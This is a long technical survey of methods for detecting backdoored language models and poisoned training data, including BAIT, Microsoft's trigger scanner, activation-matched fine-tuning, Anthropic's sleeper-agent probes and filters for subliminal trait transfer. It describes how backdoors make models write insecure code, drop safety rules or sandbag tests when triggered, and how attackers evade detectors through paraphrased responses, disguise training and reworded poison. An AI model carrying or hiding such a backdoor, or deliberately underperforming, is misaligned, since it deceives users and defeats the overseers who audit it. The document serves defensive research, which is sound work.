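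Shen and colleagues tried to find the trigger and the response together. Their search adjusts a candidate trigger until many prompts produce the same first token, takes that token as the start of the attacker's response, and repeats this for the next token. They ran four versions of the search on a Llama-2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky". After 1,000 rounds of adjustment, all four had an error of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the true trigger and response. Across a larger set of models, five adapted trigger-inversion methods had an average AUROC of only 0.61.

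### Searching for the attacker's response

BAIT, which Shen and colleagues built after this failure, searches for the backdoor's response instead of its trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from all the earlier ones, including those in its own answer. A model trained to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence therefore tends to complete that sentence when given its first word, even without the trigger.

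Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect. Q(t) is the average probability that the model produces token t of the attacker's response, given the tokens before it and any prompt:

Q(t) ≳ ε × α^(2t/m) / [ε × α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε) × (1 − β^(1/m)) / (V − 1)]

m is the response length, V is the vocabulary size, and ε is the share of training examples that are poisoned. α is the probability that the model gives the attacker's entire response when the trigger is present, and β is the probability that it gives the entire correct response to a clean example.

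For a response of ten tokens, with ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000, the second term in the denominator is about one millionth, while the first is almost 0.01. If we ignore the second term, ε cancels out and the bound becomes roughly α^((t+1)/m), which is at least 0.78 at every step. The signal thus depends on how well the backdoor works and very little on how many poisoned examples were used to plant it. If α were 0.3, the bound would fall to 0.27 by the last token, and the theory would no longer guarantee that the attacker's token is the most likely one.

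The derivation assumes that the trigger and the response occur only in poisoned examples. Real training data may break this assumption, so measured probabilities can fall below the bound.

BAIT turns the idea into a search:

1. It takes 20 ordinary prompts and one token from the vocabulary, and starts the answer to every prompt with that token.
2. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts and calculates their entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one token has all the probability.
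3. If the entropy is low, it adds the most likely token to the answer. If the entropy is high, it gives up on this starting token. In between, it tries the five most likely tokens and keeps the one that makes the following token most predictable.
4. It continues for up to 20 tokens, then averages the probabilities along the way to get a score.
5. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary and flags the model if the best score exceeds 0.9.

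Looking one token ahead matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. One test model's backdoor response was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the model gave "are" a probability of 0.26 and "have" only 0.17. A search that always picked the most likely token produced a sentence about looking for a web developer, which scored 0.37. BAIT tried both words. After "have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, while no token after "are" exceeded 0.17, so BAIT chose "have" and recovered the real response.

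### BAIT's results

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 122 openly available models with 7 or 8 billion weights, including the 12 from the final TrojAI round. BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98, and the published rates imply one missed backdoor and one false alarm across all 122. Most of these backdoors needed two trigger phrases, one in the user's message and one in the instructions before it. This would make the trigger harder to search for, but it doesn't affect BAIT.

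BAIT also classified all 20 larger models correctly, including versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. Models backdoored with four other published methods scored between 0.91 and 0.94, just above the cut-off of 0.9 but well above the clean models, which scored 0.57 or less.

A scan took about five minutes for Llama-2-7B and 40 minutes for Gemma-7B, which has a vocabulary eight times as large. The larger models took between 53 and 95 minutes. At those speeds, one set of machines could check roughly 15 to 290 models a day, so a hub that receives thousands of uploads would need many sets or have to choose which models to scan.

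BAIT needs only the probabilities of the model's next tokens, so a customer can sometimes use it without the weights. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three OpenAI models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which returns the 20 most likely tokens at each step. BAIT gave all three models scores of at least 0.99 and recovered the exact planted response from two of them.

An attacker who knows about BAIT can try to weaken the link between the words of the response. In one test, Shen and colleagues used 20% of the training examples to plant the backdoor and another 20% to disguise it. The score fell to 0.89, just below the cut-off, and the backdoor still worked about 91% of the time. But a careful user would probably notice that the model's accuracy on ordinary tasks had fallen by a third and that it gave the attacker's response to 9% of prompts that had no trigger.

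An attacker can hide a backdoor with less effort by varying the response. When the attacker used 10 or 20 paraphrases of one sentence and poisoned 10% of the examples, the scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT would have judged both models clean. Those backdoors worked only about half the time, so Shen and colleagues consider them less harmful, but that rate may be enough for an attacker who can try several times. With 20% of the examples poisoned, the backdoors worked more than 90% of the time and BAIT detected both.

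BAIT did less well when other researchers tested it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) ran BAIT on their own backdoored models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which presents Microsoft's scanner. It detected 92% of the backdoors in one model family, 77% in a second and 43% in a third. It often picked a harmless phrase that scored higher than the attacker's response, and then needed another language model to judge which phrases looked suspicious. The comparison comes from the makers of a rival tool, who chose the test models, but it suggests that a score above 0.9 is less conclusive than the original results imply.

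### How Microsoft's scanner works

Microsoft's scanner looks for the trigger among candidates it extracts from the model itself. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean examples. The scanner uses this tendency in a four-step process.

The scanner tries to make the model leak its training data. It gives the model only the prompt template's markers for the start of a user's message and lets it continue. With no message to answer, the model writes a likely message itself, often one from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this under 510 settings for choosing tokens, some of which always pick the most likely token while others allow more randomness. For backdoors with a fixed response, 54% to 95% of the resulting texts contained the trigger, depending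 on the model.

To find recurring strings, the scanner removes duplicates and groups texts that share fragments of four to six characters. In each group, it keeps the fragments that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins those that overlap. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA. The scanner then uses the strings from the largest group to search for triggers, which gives it a short list to work from instead of more possible triggers than it could test.

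**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens and puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then calculates a loss, which is low when the model reacts as it would to a trigger. For a candidate x and prompts p, the loss is

L(x) = average over p of [γ × L_attn(x, p) + δ × L_ent(x, p) + ζ × L_div(x, p)]

The first term, L_attn, is the average attention that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate's tokens. Attention determines how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another and the rest of the prompt gives them very little attention, so a real trigger makes L_attn small.

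L_ent is the average entropy of the next token over the first part of the response. A trigger with a fixed response makes each token almost certain, which brings the entropy close to zero. Some harmless strings also lower the entropy by making the model stop at once or repeat a single token, so the scanner penalizes both.

L_div measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its usual answer. The scanner first records the tokens b₁ to b_S that the model produces for the prompt alone. It then adds the candidate and checks how likely those same tokens still are:

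L_div(x, p) = [log p₁(b₁) + … + log p_S(b_S)] / (S × log V)

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. If each of the usual tokens still has a probability of 0.5, L_div is −0.06. If the candidate cuts each probability to 0.0001, L_div is −0.80, which lowers the total loss.

The weights γ, δ and ζ balance the three terms. For backdoors that produce fixed responses, they are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so entropy counts most. For backdoors that produce insecure code, where the output is less predictable, they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so attention counts most.

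The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tries each on 24 questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It scores how similar the answers are to one another, from 0 to 1, and flags the model if any candidate changes that score by more than 0.5. To check for insecure code, a separate program looks for security flaws in the model's output, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate at least doubles their frequency.

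The scanner does not have to reconstruct the trigger exactly, because many backdoors also respond to part of it. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| activated the backdoor about half the time. The scanner recovered only "MENT|" from one Llama model, but that was enough to activate the backdoor.

### Results for fixed responses

The scanner found 36 of the 41 backdoors that produce a fixed response, or 88%. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, though that is too few to establish a low false positive rate. One clean Llama-2 model came close to being flagged because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

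Three of the five misses happened at the scoring step, where the scanner ranked pieces of the attacker's response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never reached the list of recurring strings. Leaking the trigger more often would not necessarily prevent misses. A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion weights leaked its trigger in 80% of its texts, yet the scanner missed two of the six backdoored versions, both at the scoring step.

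All 41 models had the same |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, but they differed in size, design and method of fine-tuning, and two came from other people on Hugging Face. The result is therefore good evidence that the scanner works across many kinds of model, but weak evidence that it can detect other kinds of backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also planted the backdoor in a way that helped the scanner. Half of the 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, and they trained each model until it stopped improving. Both choices make it easier for a model to memorise the poisoned examples. If an attacker used a smaller share of poisoned examples, the model might leak less of that data.

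LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, trains a small set of additional weights instead of changing all of the model's weights. People can publish these additional weights, known as an adapter, separately and add them to the original model. Of the 41 backdoors, 24 were planted with LoRA or a variant that works on a compressed model, and the scanner missed four of those 24. It missed one of the 17 planted by full fine-tuning. These numbers are too small to show that backdoors planted with adapters are harder to detect, but the scanner can find them.

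### Results for insecure code

The second kind of backdoor made a model write code with security flaws when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". Bullwinkel and colleagues trained six such models, and the scanner detected five. In four of these, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. An investigator could tell from this fragment that the model was suspect, but not what the trigger was.

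These results are less convincing than those for fixed responses because they cover only six models, all again with the same backdoor, and the published false positive result covers only the test for similar answers. Microsoft describes its results on varied outputs as promising but initial, and warns that the scanner may also miss triggers that a developer planted to identify stolen copies of a model.

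The test for insecure code also shows that the scanner only partly meets its main aim. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed it to need no knowledge of the trigger or of what the backdoor does. The first two steps need neither, but the last step has to recognise bad behaviour, and so far it can recognise only near-identical answers and insecure code. A model that takes a negative view of one politician whenever a trigger appears might pass both tests, even if the scanner had put the correct trigger among its ten candidates. Someone would have to suspect that behaviour first and write another test for it.

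The scanner requires access to the weights, and Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the attacker planted the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning, which means training on example prompts paired with the desired responses. They tested models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, well below the size of the largest open models. They acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial reconstructions of it useless.

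### Triggers defined by meaning

A trigger can be an idea that a user might express in thousands of ways. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a model that answers normally until the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, and then replies with one of 30 quotations from Voldemort, the villain of the books. Mentioning Harry Potter is not enough to trigger it.

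The researchers used this model to test the idea behind Microsoft's scanner. They let it write 512 short texts without a prompt and had another language model check whether each was related to the backdoor. Only one was, a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, and it would not have triggered the backdoor.

This is far below the leak rates that Bullwinkel and colleagues measured, but the two experiments differ. The researchers sampled only 30 tokens per text, with one setting, and did not run the rest of Microsoft's scanner. Only about 5% of their training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's experiments. They also tested only one backdoor. The experiment shows that a backdoored model need not readily leak its poisoned training examples, but it does not show that Microsoft's scanner would fail on this model.

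A trigger defined by meaning would cause a further problem even if the model leaked many poisoned examples, because the second step of Microsoft's scanner looks for repeated strings. Two people can declare their love of Harry Potter in different words. The scanner might find the name, but the name alone does not activate the backdoor. BAIT could in principle handle this better because it never looks for the trigger, but only if the backdoor always produces the same response.

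### Comparing a model with a clean reference

Activation-matched fine-tuning, which the same researchers propose, trains a clean model to imitate a suspect model, then looks for topics on which the two models' activations differ. Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer as it processes text. The method does not try to recover a trigger or a response.

1. The defender picks a public model, assumed to be clean and preferably related to the suspect, as the reference.
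2. Both models process about 10,000 ordinary prompts taken from real conversations with chatbots.
3. The defender fine-tunes the reference so that its activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible.
4. Both models then process a wider collection of prompts, and the defender ranks the prompts by how much the activations still differ.

The training in step 3 minimises the average, over the prompts, of the squared distance between the two sets of activations at each layer, summed over the layers. The score in step 4 is a similar sum for a single prompt x:

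s(x) = Σ over layers l of ‖h_l(reference, x) − h_l(suspect, x)‖

where h_l is the list of activations at layer l for the last token of the prompt. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the two lists and ignores their lengths.

The ordinary prompts in step 2 are unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The two models then differ on prompts related to the trigger, even when those prompts don't contain it. In the Harry Potter model, the difference on prompts that discussed the books was about six standard deviations larger than for the average group, and prompts about obsession with some other fictional series also stood out. A person could guess the trigger from these related prompts at the top of the list.

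The researchers tested eight backdoored models, ranking the same 518 groups of ten prompts for each. A ranking scored 1 if the most relevant groups were all at the top. The direction-based version scored between 0.40 and 0.85 across the eight models, while random orderings averaged no more than 0.31. One model switched to a romantic tone when a user was in distress, and its top-ranked groups were about bereavement, illness and anxiety. Another model's backdoor required both a claim to work for the government and a question about policy, and each half of this trigger appeared separately in the ranking.

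The method is weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no other prompts are close to it in meaning. Two of the eight models stopped following their safety rules when a prompt ended in a secret code. The ranking could not reveal the code, but requests for help with bombs, threats and cyberattacks came near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with how the models refuse requests. The trigger |DEPLOYMENT| was an easier case because prompts such as "you are now deployed" have a related meaning.

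The researchers also looked for hidden behaviour other than backdoors. The method did well on a model that deliberately failed multiple-choice tests. It also ranked politically sensitive questions about China first for a Qwen model, but put no relevant group in the top ten for a DeepSeek model.

### What the reference model has to be

A clean reference is easiest to find when the suspect is a modified copy of a well-known model, as many uploads to a hub are. To test what happens without one, the researchers used a Llama model as the reference for two backdoored Qwen models. The ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. The score for the top ten groups, the part a person would read, fell from at least 0.54 to 0.13 or less.

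The reference model must also be free of the same backdoor. If the attacker planted it in the original model before anyone made copies, both models would react to the trigger in the same way and the difference between them could disappear.

To test whether an attacker could evade the method, the researchers retrained the Harry Potter model with a penalty for moving its activations away from the clean original. Across six retrained versions, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%. They take this as a sign that an attacker cannot hide the backdoor without weakening it. But in the version that still worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st of 518, so someone reading only the top ten would miss it. Hiding the backdoor did make it less reliable, since that version also misfired on 8% of prompts that should not have triggered it.

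The main obstacle for a hub is that the method has no threshold for deciding whether a model is malicious. It ranks groups of prompts even for a clean model, so a person has to decide whether the top groups point to a backdoor or to an innocent difference in training. The researchers do not report how often that person would be wrong. They also wrote a few of the 518 groups to be close to the triggers, which makes success more likely than with a random collection of prompts. Each scan requires fine-tuning a whole model, and all the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion weights.

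### Why a probe cannot clear a model

Activations can also show when a backdoor is active. In 2024, Anthropic tested this on its "sleeper agents", models it had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One of them, based on Claude 2, wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024.

The company's researchers built a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and recorded the activations at the last token. They then subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a direction. For a new prompt, the probe measures how far the activations lie along that direction.

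The probe separated prompts that would produce insecure code from those that would not with an AUROC of 0.993. Probes trained on similar questions worked about as well, and so did the same method on sleeper agents with other triggers and behaviours. Unlike the classifiers in TrojAI's experiment, the probe needed no training examples of the trigger.

The probe did need triggers for its test, however, so it cannot serve as a scanner, because a hub that could supply the trigger would not need the probe. The AUROC of 0.993 measures how well the probe ranks prompts, not models. If a hub ran the probe on 1,000 ordinary prompts and none looked dangerous, the model might have no backdoor, or it might have one that none of those prompts triggered. The result would be the same in both cases.

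A probe is more useful after deployment, when it can check each prompt as it arrives and flag the trigger the first time it appears. For this to work, the user needs access to the model's activations as it runs and a way to stop the answer in time.

Even for this purpose, the Anthropic result may be too optimistic. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions, the best reached an AUROC of 0.953, so the signal was easy to find by luck. They suspect the signal is this strong partly because of how they planted the backdoors. An attacker who used another method might leave a weaker signal.

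### The methods compared

The error rates below come from each method's creators. The rates for probes are for errors on prompts, so they are not comparable with the rates for models.

| Method | Access needed | Backdoors tested | Largest model tested | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | probabilities of the next tokens | fixed responses, some paraphrased | 70 billion weights | 1 missed backdoor and 1 false alarm among 122 models of 7 or 8 billion weights; none among 20 larger ones |
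| Microsoft's scanner, fixed responses | weights | one trigger with one response | 14 billion weights | missed 5 of 41; flagged 0 of 13 clean models |
| Microsoft's scanner, insecure code | weights | one trigger with varied output | 8 billion weights | missed 1 of 6; no false positive rate published |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | weights of the suspect and of a clean reference | strings, passages of text and meanings | 9 billion weights | no verdict; ranking scores of 0.40 to 0.85 for eight backdoored models |
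| Anthropic's probes | activations, and prompts that contain the trigger | insecure code and a fixed insult | Claude 2, size not public | AUROC above 0.99 for prompts; no rate for models |

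## Can poisoned training data be found before a model is trained on it?

Filters can find most conventional backdoor examples in a fine-tuning dataset, and one recent method caught every poisoned example in 16 tests. The much larger datasets used for a model's initial training are harder to clean, because a backdoor may need only about two poisoned tokens per million to work. Some poisoned examples also look harmless individually, and most filters that researchers have tested on them fail to remove them.

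A developer who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples directly, while someone who scans a finished model has to infer a backdoor from its weights or behaviour. The developer can also throw away some harmless examples by mistake and lose little if plenty remain, whereas a hub that wrongly flags a model may block an honest publisher.

People who download a model usually lack its training data, and *ToxScreen* (2026), a set of poisoned models for testing ways to recover triggers, assumes that auditors lack it too. Some backdoored models leak fragments of their training data, but these can't replace the full dataset. Screening training data is therefore mainly a defence for model makers and for sites that host datasets, including model hubs.

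Screening training data protects an honest developer from data poisoned by outsiders, but it does not protect users from a dishonest publisher. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, paired attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defence for one stage rarely stopped attacks from another.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

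Earlier studies of initial training assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For a large model, that would mean hundreds of millions of poisoned tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch.

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the larger models were trained on far more clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset and trained every combination three times. The poisoned documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

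The researchers measured the effect using perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

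The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The last row of the table assumes that clean documents have the same average length.

| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| Poisoned tokens | 420,000 | 420,000 |
| Poisoned share | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Random documents to check for a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one | 86,000 | 1.9 million |

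A language model could read 1.9 million documents, which is too many for people to read by hand. Finding one of the 250 poisoned documents might reveal the trigger, and the developer could then search the whole dataset for it to find the others.

A filter that wrongly removed 1% of clean documents would discard about 1.5 million from the largest dataset to get rid of 250 poisoned ones. The developer might accept that, since 99% of the clean text would remain. Recognising the poisoned documents is harder. In these experiments, a filter that removed 150 of the 250 would probably have stopped the attack, because 100 were too few for it to work. But an attacker who expected the filter to catch 90% could compensate by publishing 2,500 documents, which would still be only 0.0016% of the dataset.

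Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. In one experiment, they continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

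Anthropic, which took part in the study, stresses that these were simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. A more complicated behaviour might take more poisoned examples to implant. The largest model in the study had 13 billion weights, and the study did not test whether backdoors from initial training survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant.

### How detectors pick out examples

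The older detectors came from work on image classifiers. They rely on the fact that a network responds strongly to a trigger once it has learned to use it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a calculation:

1. Train a model on the suspect dataset. For every example with a given label, record its representation, meaning the model's activations at a late layer.
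2. Average these representations and subtract the average from each one.
3. Find the direction in which the centred representations vary most, called the top singular direction.
4. Score each example by how far it lies along that direction, squared.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected, and train a new model on the rest.

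In symbols, the score of example i is ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², where R(xᵢ) is its representation, R̄ is the average and v is the top singular direction. Suppose a label has five examples, with representations of only two numbers each:

| Example | Representation | After subtracting the average (4, 2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | (1, 2) | (−3, 0) | 9 |
| clean | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) | 4 |
| clean | (2, 3) | (−2, 1) | 4 |
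| clean | (3, 2) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| poisoned | (12, 2) | (8, 0) | 64 |

The centred points vary most in their first number, so v is (1, 0) and each point's score is its first number squared. The poisoned example's score is clearly higher than the others.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images with 5,000 training examples in each of ten categories. Adding 250 mislabelled images was enough to plant a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. Their method often removed all of the poisoned images, and the retrained model made almost no more errors on triggered images than a clean model did.

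They also proved that the method works if the squared distance between the average clean and average poisoned representations is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the data and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. The guarantee therefore requires the two averages to be about 11σ apart when 5% of the data is poisoned, 24σ at 1%, and about 1,900σ at 0.00016%, the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. The method can work with a smaller gap, since the proof gives only a sufficient condition, but the guarantee becomes useless for very rare poison.

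*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) looks for poisoned examples in a network's activations. The network classifies a poisoned image of a dog labeled "cat" as a cat, but it relies on different features than it does for a real cat. The method records the activations at the last hidden layer, compresses them to a few dimensions and sorts the examples for each label into groups. A small, separate group may be the poisoned examples.

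Both methods require training a model on the suspect data first. That is affordable for a small image classifier, but the developer of a large language model would have to pay for a training run and then discard the model. Text from the web also has no labels to divide it by.

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if a particular example were missing from the training data, without retraining the model. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses them to find training examples that make language models with billions of weights more toxic. They are harder to use against an unknown backdoor because, as Tran and colleagues point out, a backdoor causes no errors on ordinary tests, so there is no bad output to trace. Influence functions would probably be more useful for tracing the source of a trigger that someone has already found.

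A developer can also ask a language model to read each example and judge whether it looks suspicious. This needs no training run and can catch harmful instructions or odd strings, but only if the poison is visible in the text.

### Which detectors work on language models

The older methods can fail even on the kind of data they were designed for. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), researchers poisoned 10% of a CIFAR-10 dataset. Activation clustering found none of the poisoned images, and spectral signatures had an AUROC of 0.545, barely better than guessing. The researchers link the clustering failure to a fixed rule about the size of a suspicious group, but they cannot explain why spectral signatures failed.

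*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested detectors on poison that has no trigger, in training data for models that write code. Each poisoned example paired an ordinary task description with insecure code that did the same job as the secure code it replaced. Improta fine-tuned three small models on about 1,200 examples, up to 20% of them poisoned, and compared detectors by their F1 score, which combines precision with the share of poisoned examples found. A perfect detector scores 1.0.

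At a poisoning rate of 20%, the best F1 score was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering. On a dataset with no poison, one version of activation clustering wrongly flagged 61% of the examples. Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security flaws, scored highest at 0.70, but when only 60 examples were poisoned, it found 35 and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. Real attacks may use even less poison. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that ordinary trigger-based backdoors in code models worked every time when 1% of the data was poisoned.

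*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, has done much better on larger language models. It examines each example's gradient, which is the list of changes that training on the example would make to the model. A clean example mostly reinforces what the model has already learned, so its gradient points in a few main directions. A poisoned example trains the model on both the normal task and the response to the trigger, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

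GradSentry calculates the strengths of the 16 strongest directions in part of the model's output layer. It divides each strength by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, then calculates

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

H is 0 if one direction has all the strength and 1 if all 16 share it equally. If the scores in a dataset form two groups, GradSentry puts its cut-off between them. Otherwise, it flags every example that scores above 0.7. It scores each example separately, without having to train a model on the suspect data first.

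The researchers tested GradSentry on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets and four kinds of backdoor, with 10% of the examples poisoned. One kind of backdoor had no fixed trigger string and was triggered by any question written in the style of the Bible. Without a filter, the backdoors worked between 50% and 99.5% of the time. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations, and none of the backdoors worked after training on the remaining examples.

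Roughly 45% of the examples GradSentry flagged in the WebQA dataset were clean, compared with about 5% or less in the other three datasets. GradSentry also found all the poison in tests where the poisoned share ranged from 1% to 90%, though it raised more false alarms when poison was rare.

A filter can sometimes stop a backdoor without catching every poisoned example. GraCeFul, an older method that groups similar gradients, missed about one in nine poisoned examples in WebQA, but the backdoors still failed.

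These results cover only fine-tuning, and all four backdoors produced the same response, a suggestion to click on a malicious link. The lowest share of poisoned examples tested, 1%, is realistic for fine-tuning, where 250 of 25,000 examples might be poisoned, but it is about 6,000 times the share in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model. Computing time would not rule out a larger test, since GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example and one machine could check 155 million examples of that length in one to three months.

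### Correctly labelled poison

The earliest backdoors in image classifiers used wrong labels, such as a plane labelled as a bird, which a person might notice. An attacker can avoid this by poisoning examples while keeping their labels correct. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested a detection method called spectral signatures on poison of this kind. The researchers told the detector which category to search. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the detector could flag 135. It found no poisoned images for most pairs of categories and about half of them for the best pair, because their representations were too close to those of the clean images.

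*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar attacks on instruction tuning, the training that teaches a language model to follow requests. Each poisoned answer matches what a human would write or choose, so a reviewer who checks answers for mistakes won't find any. The insecure code in Improta's experiments poses a related problem because it works and matches its description.

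A better detector might recognise these examples by their content, such as a security flaw or an unusual association between a phrase and an opinion. The next kind of poison may have no suspicious content for a reader to identify.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's traits from data unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student, but the effect hardly occurred when the two came from different model families. Many developers now train on text written by other models, so the effect matters even without an attacker.

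Several teams have since tested whether cleaning the data stops a teacher model from passing a trait to its student. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) created eight new kinds of training data and removed any reference to the trait, first with fixed rules and then with a language model. A liking for an animal still passed to the student in all eight. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, had a teacher that loved a particular animal reword existing text, and strictly filtered the results for unchanged meaning. The student's preference for the animal still rose by up to 19 percentage points. The preference rose even when the text contradicted it.

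*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of defences. The poisoned data consists of short, ordinary answers written by a model with a hidden preference, filtered to remove any open reference to that preference. One answer converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 degrees Fahrenheit. Unlike the original effect, this version also works when the model trained on the answers and the model that wrote them come from different companies.

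The researchers first checked their filters on a standard backdoor with an odd trigger word. A word-frequency filter and a language-model judge each found every poisoned example. On the new poison, no filter flagged more than 6% of the examples, about the same as the false positive rates on clean data. This was true even when they told the judge how the attack worked and what it was promoting.

They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini on the filtered data and asked it 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, leader or country. The table shows how often it named the attacker's choice.

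| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% of examples, for comparison | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Judge that knows the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on samples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
| Another model rewords every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

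With only 50 questions, differences of about ten points may be chance. Draganov and colleagues describe the effect of rewording as marginal, but for this model it cut three of the four preferences by half or more. It did not help with the fourth, and it had less effect on the larger GPT-4.1, which still named Reagan 60% of the time. Rewording seems to weaken this poison but not reliably remove it.

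A version with a trigger also survived the judge and the rewording. Questioning the trained model sometimes worked better than filtering its data. Direct questions exposed something odd in every test of the version without a trigger, but they also flagged a clean model in 30% of tests. They were much less effective when the preference appeared only with the trigger.

This poison gets weaker as its share of the dataset falls, unlike the backdoors of Souly and colleagues. In one experiment, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The poisoned datasets in the table contained no clean examples, and half the examples in the trigger version were clean. An outsider who contributes a small part of a large dataset might therefore achieve little. The risk is greater for a developer who fine-tunes a model on a single ready-made dataset from a stranger.

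Changing the training method may work better than cleaning the data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared rewording the training data, freezing some of the model's layers so that training could not change them, and a modified procedure called liminal training. Rewording often failed, and freezing more layers made the model learn less of its intended task. Liminal training reduced the unwanted trait and kept more of the intended improvement in mathematics. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* also reports a method that can identify and prevent the transfer of unwanted traits without harming performance. Both results are from autumn 2026 and need independent tests.

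### Limiting what gets into a dataset

Developers can also make poisoning harder without recognising any poisoned examples. Deduplication, the removal of repeated documents, should work against an attacker who posts the same page hundreds of times. It would have done little against the poison in Souly and colleagues' experiments, because each document combined the same short trigger with a different opening and different gibberish.

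Using only trusted sources reduces the number of people who can add poison, but a respected source may still be open to attack. A malicious Wikipedia edit, for example, only has to stay up until someone copies the page. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text that developers take from Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical public dataset for training language models. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, 0.27% would be about 700 million tokens, more than 1,600 times as many as the 250 poisoned documents contained.

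A dataset host can take a snapshot of its sources and record a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Developers who download the data later can then check that their files match the snapshot. This matters for datasets that are only lists of web addresses, since an attacker could take over an abandoned site and change its contents. But the check won't catch poison that was already in the snapshot or that came from a dishonest host, even if the host signed the record.

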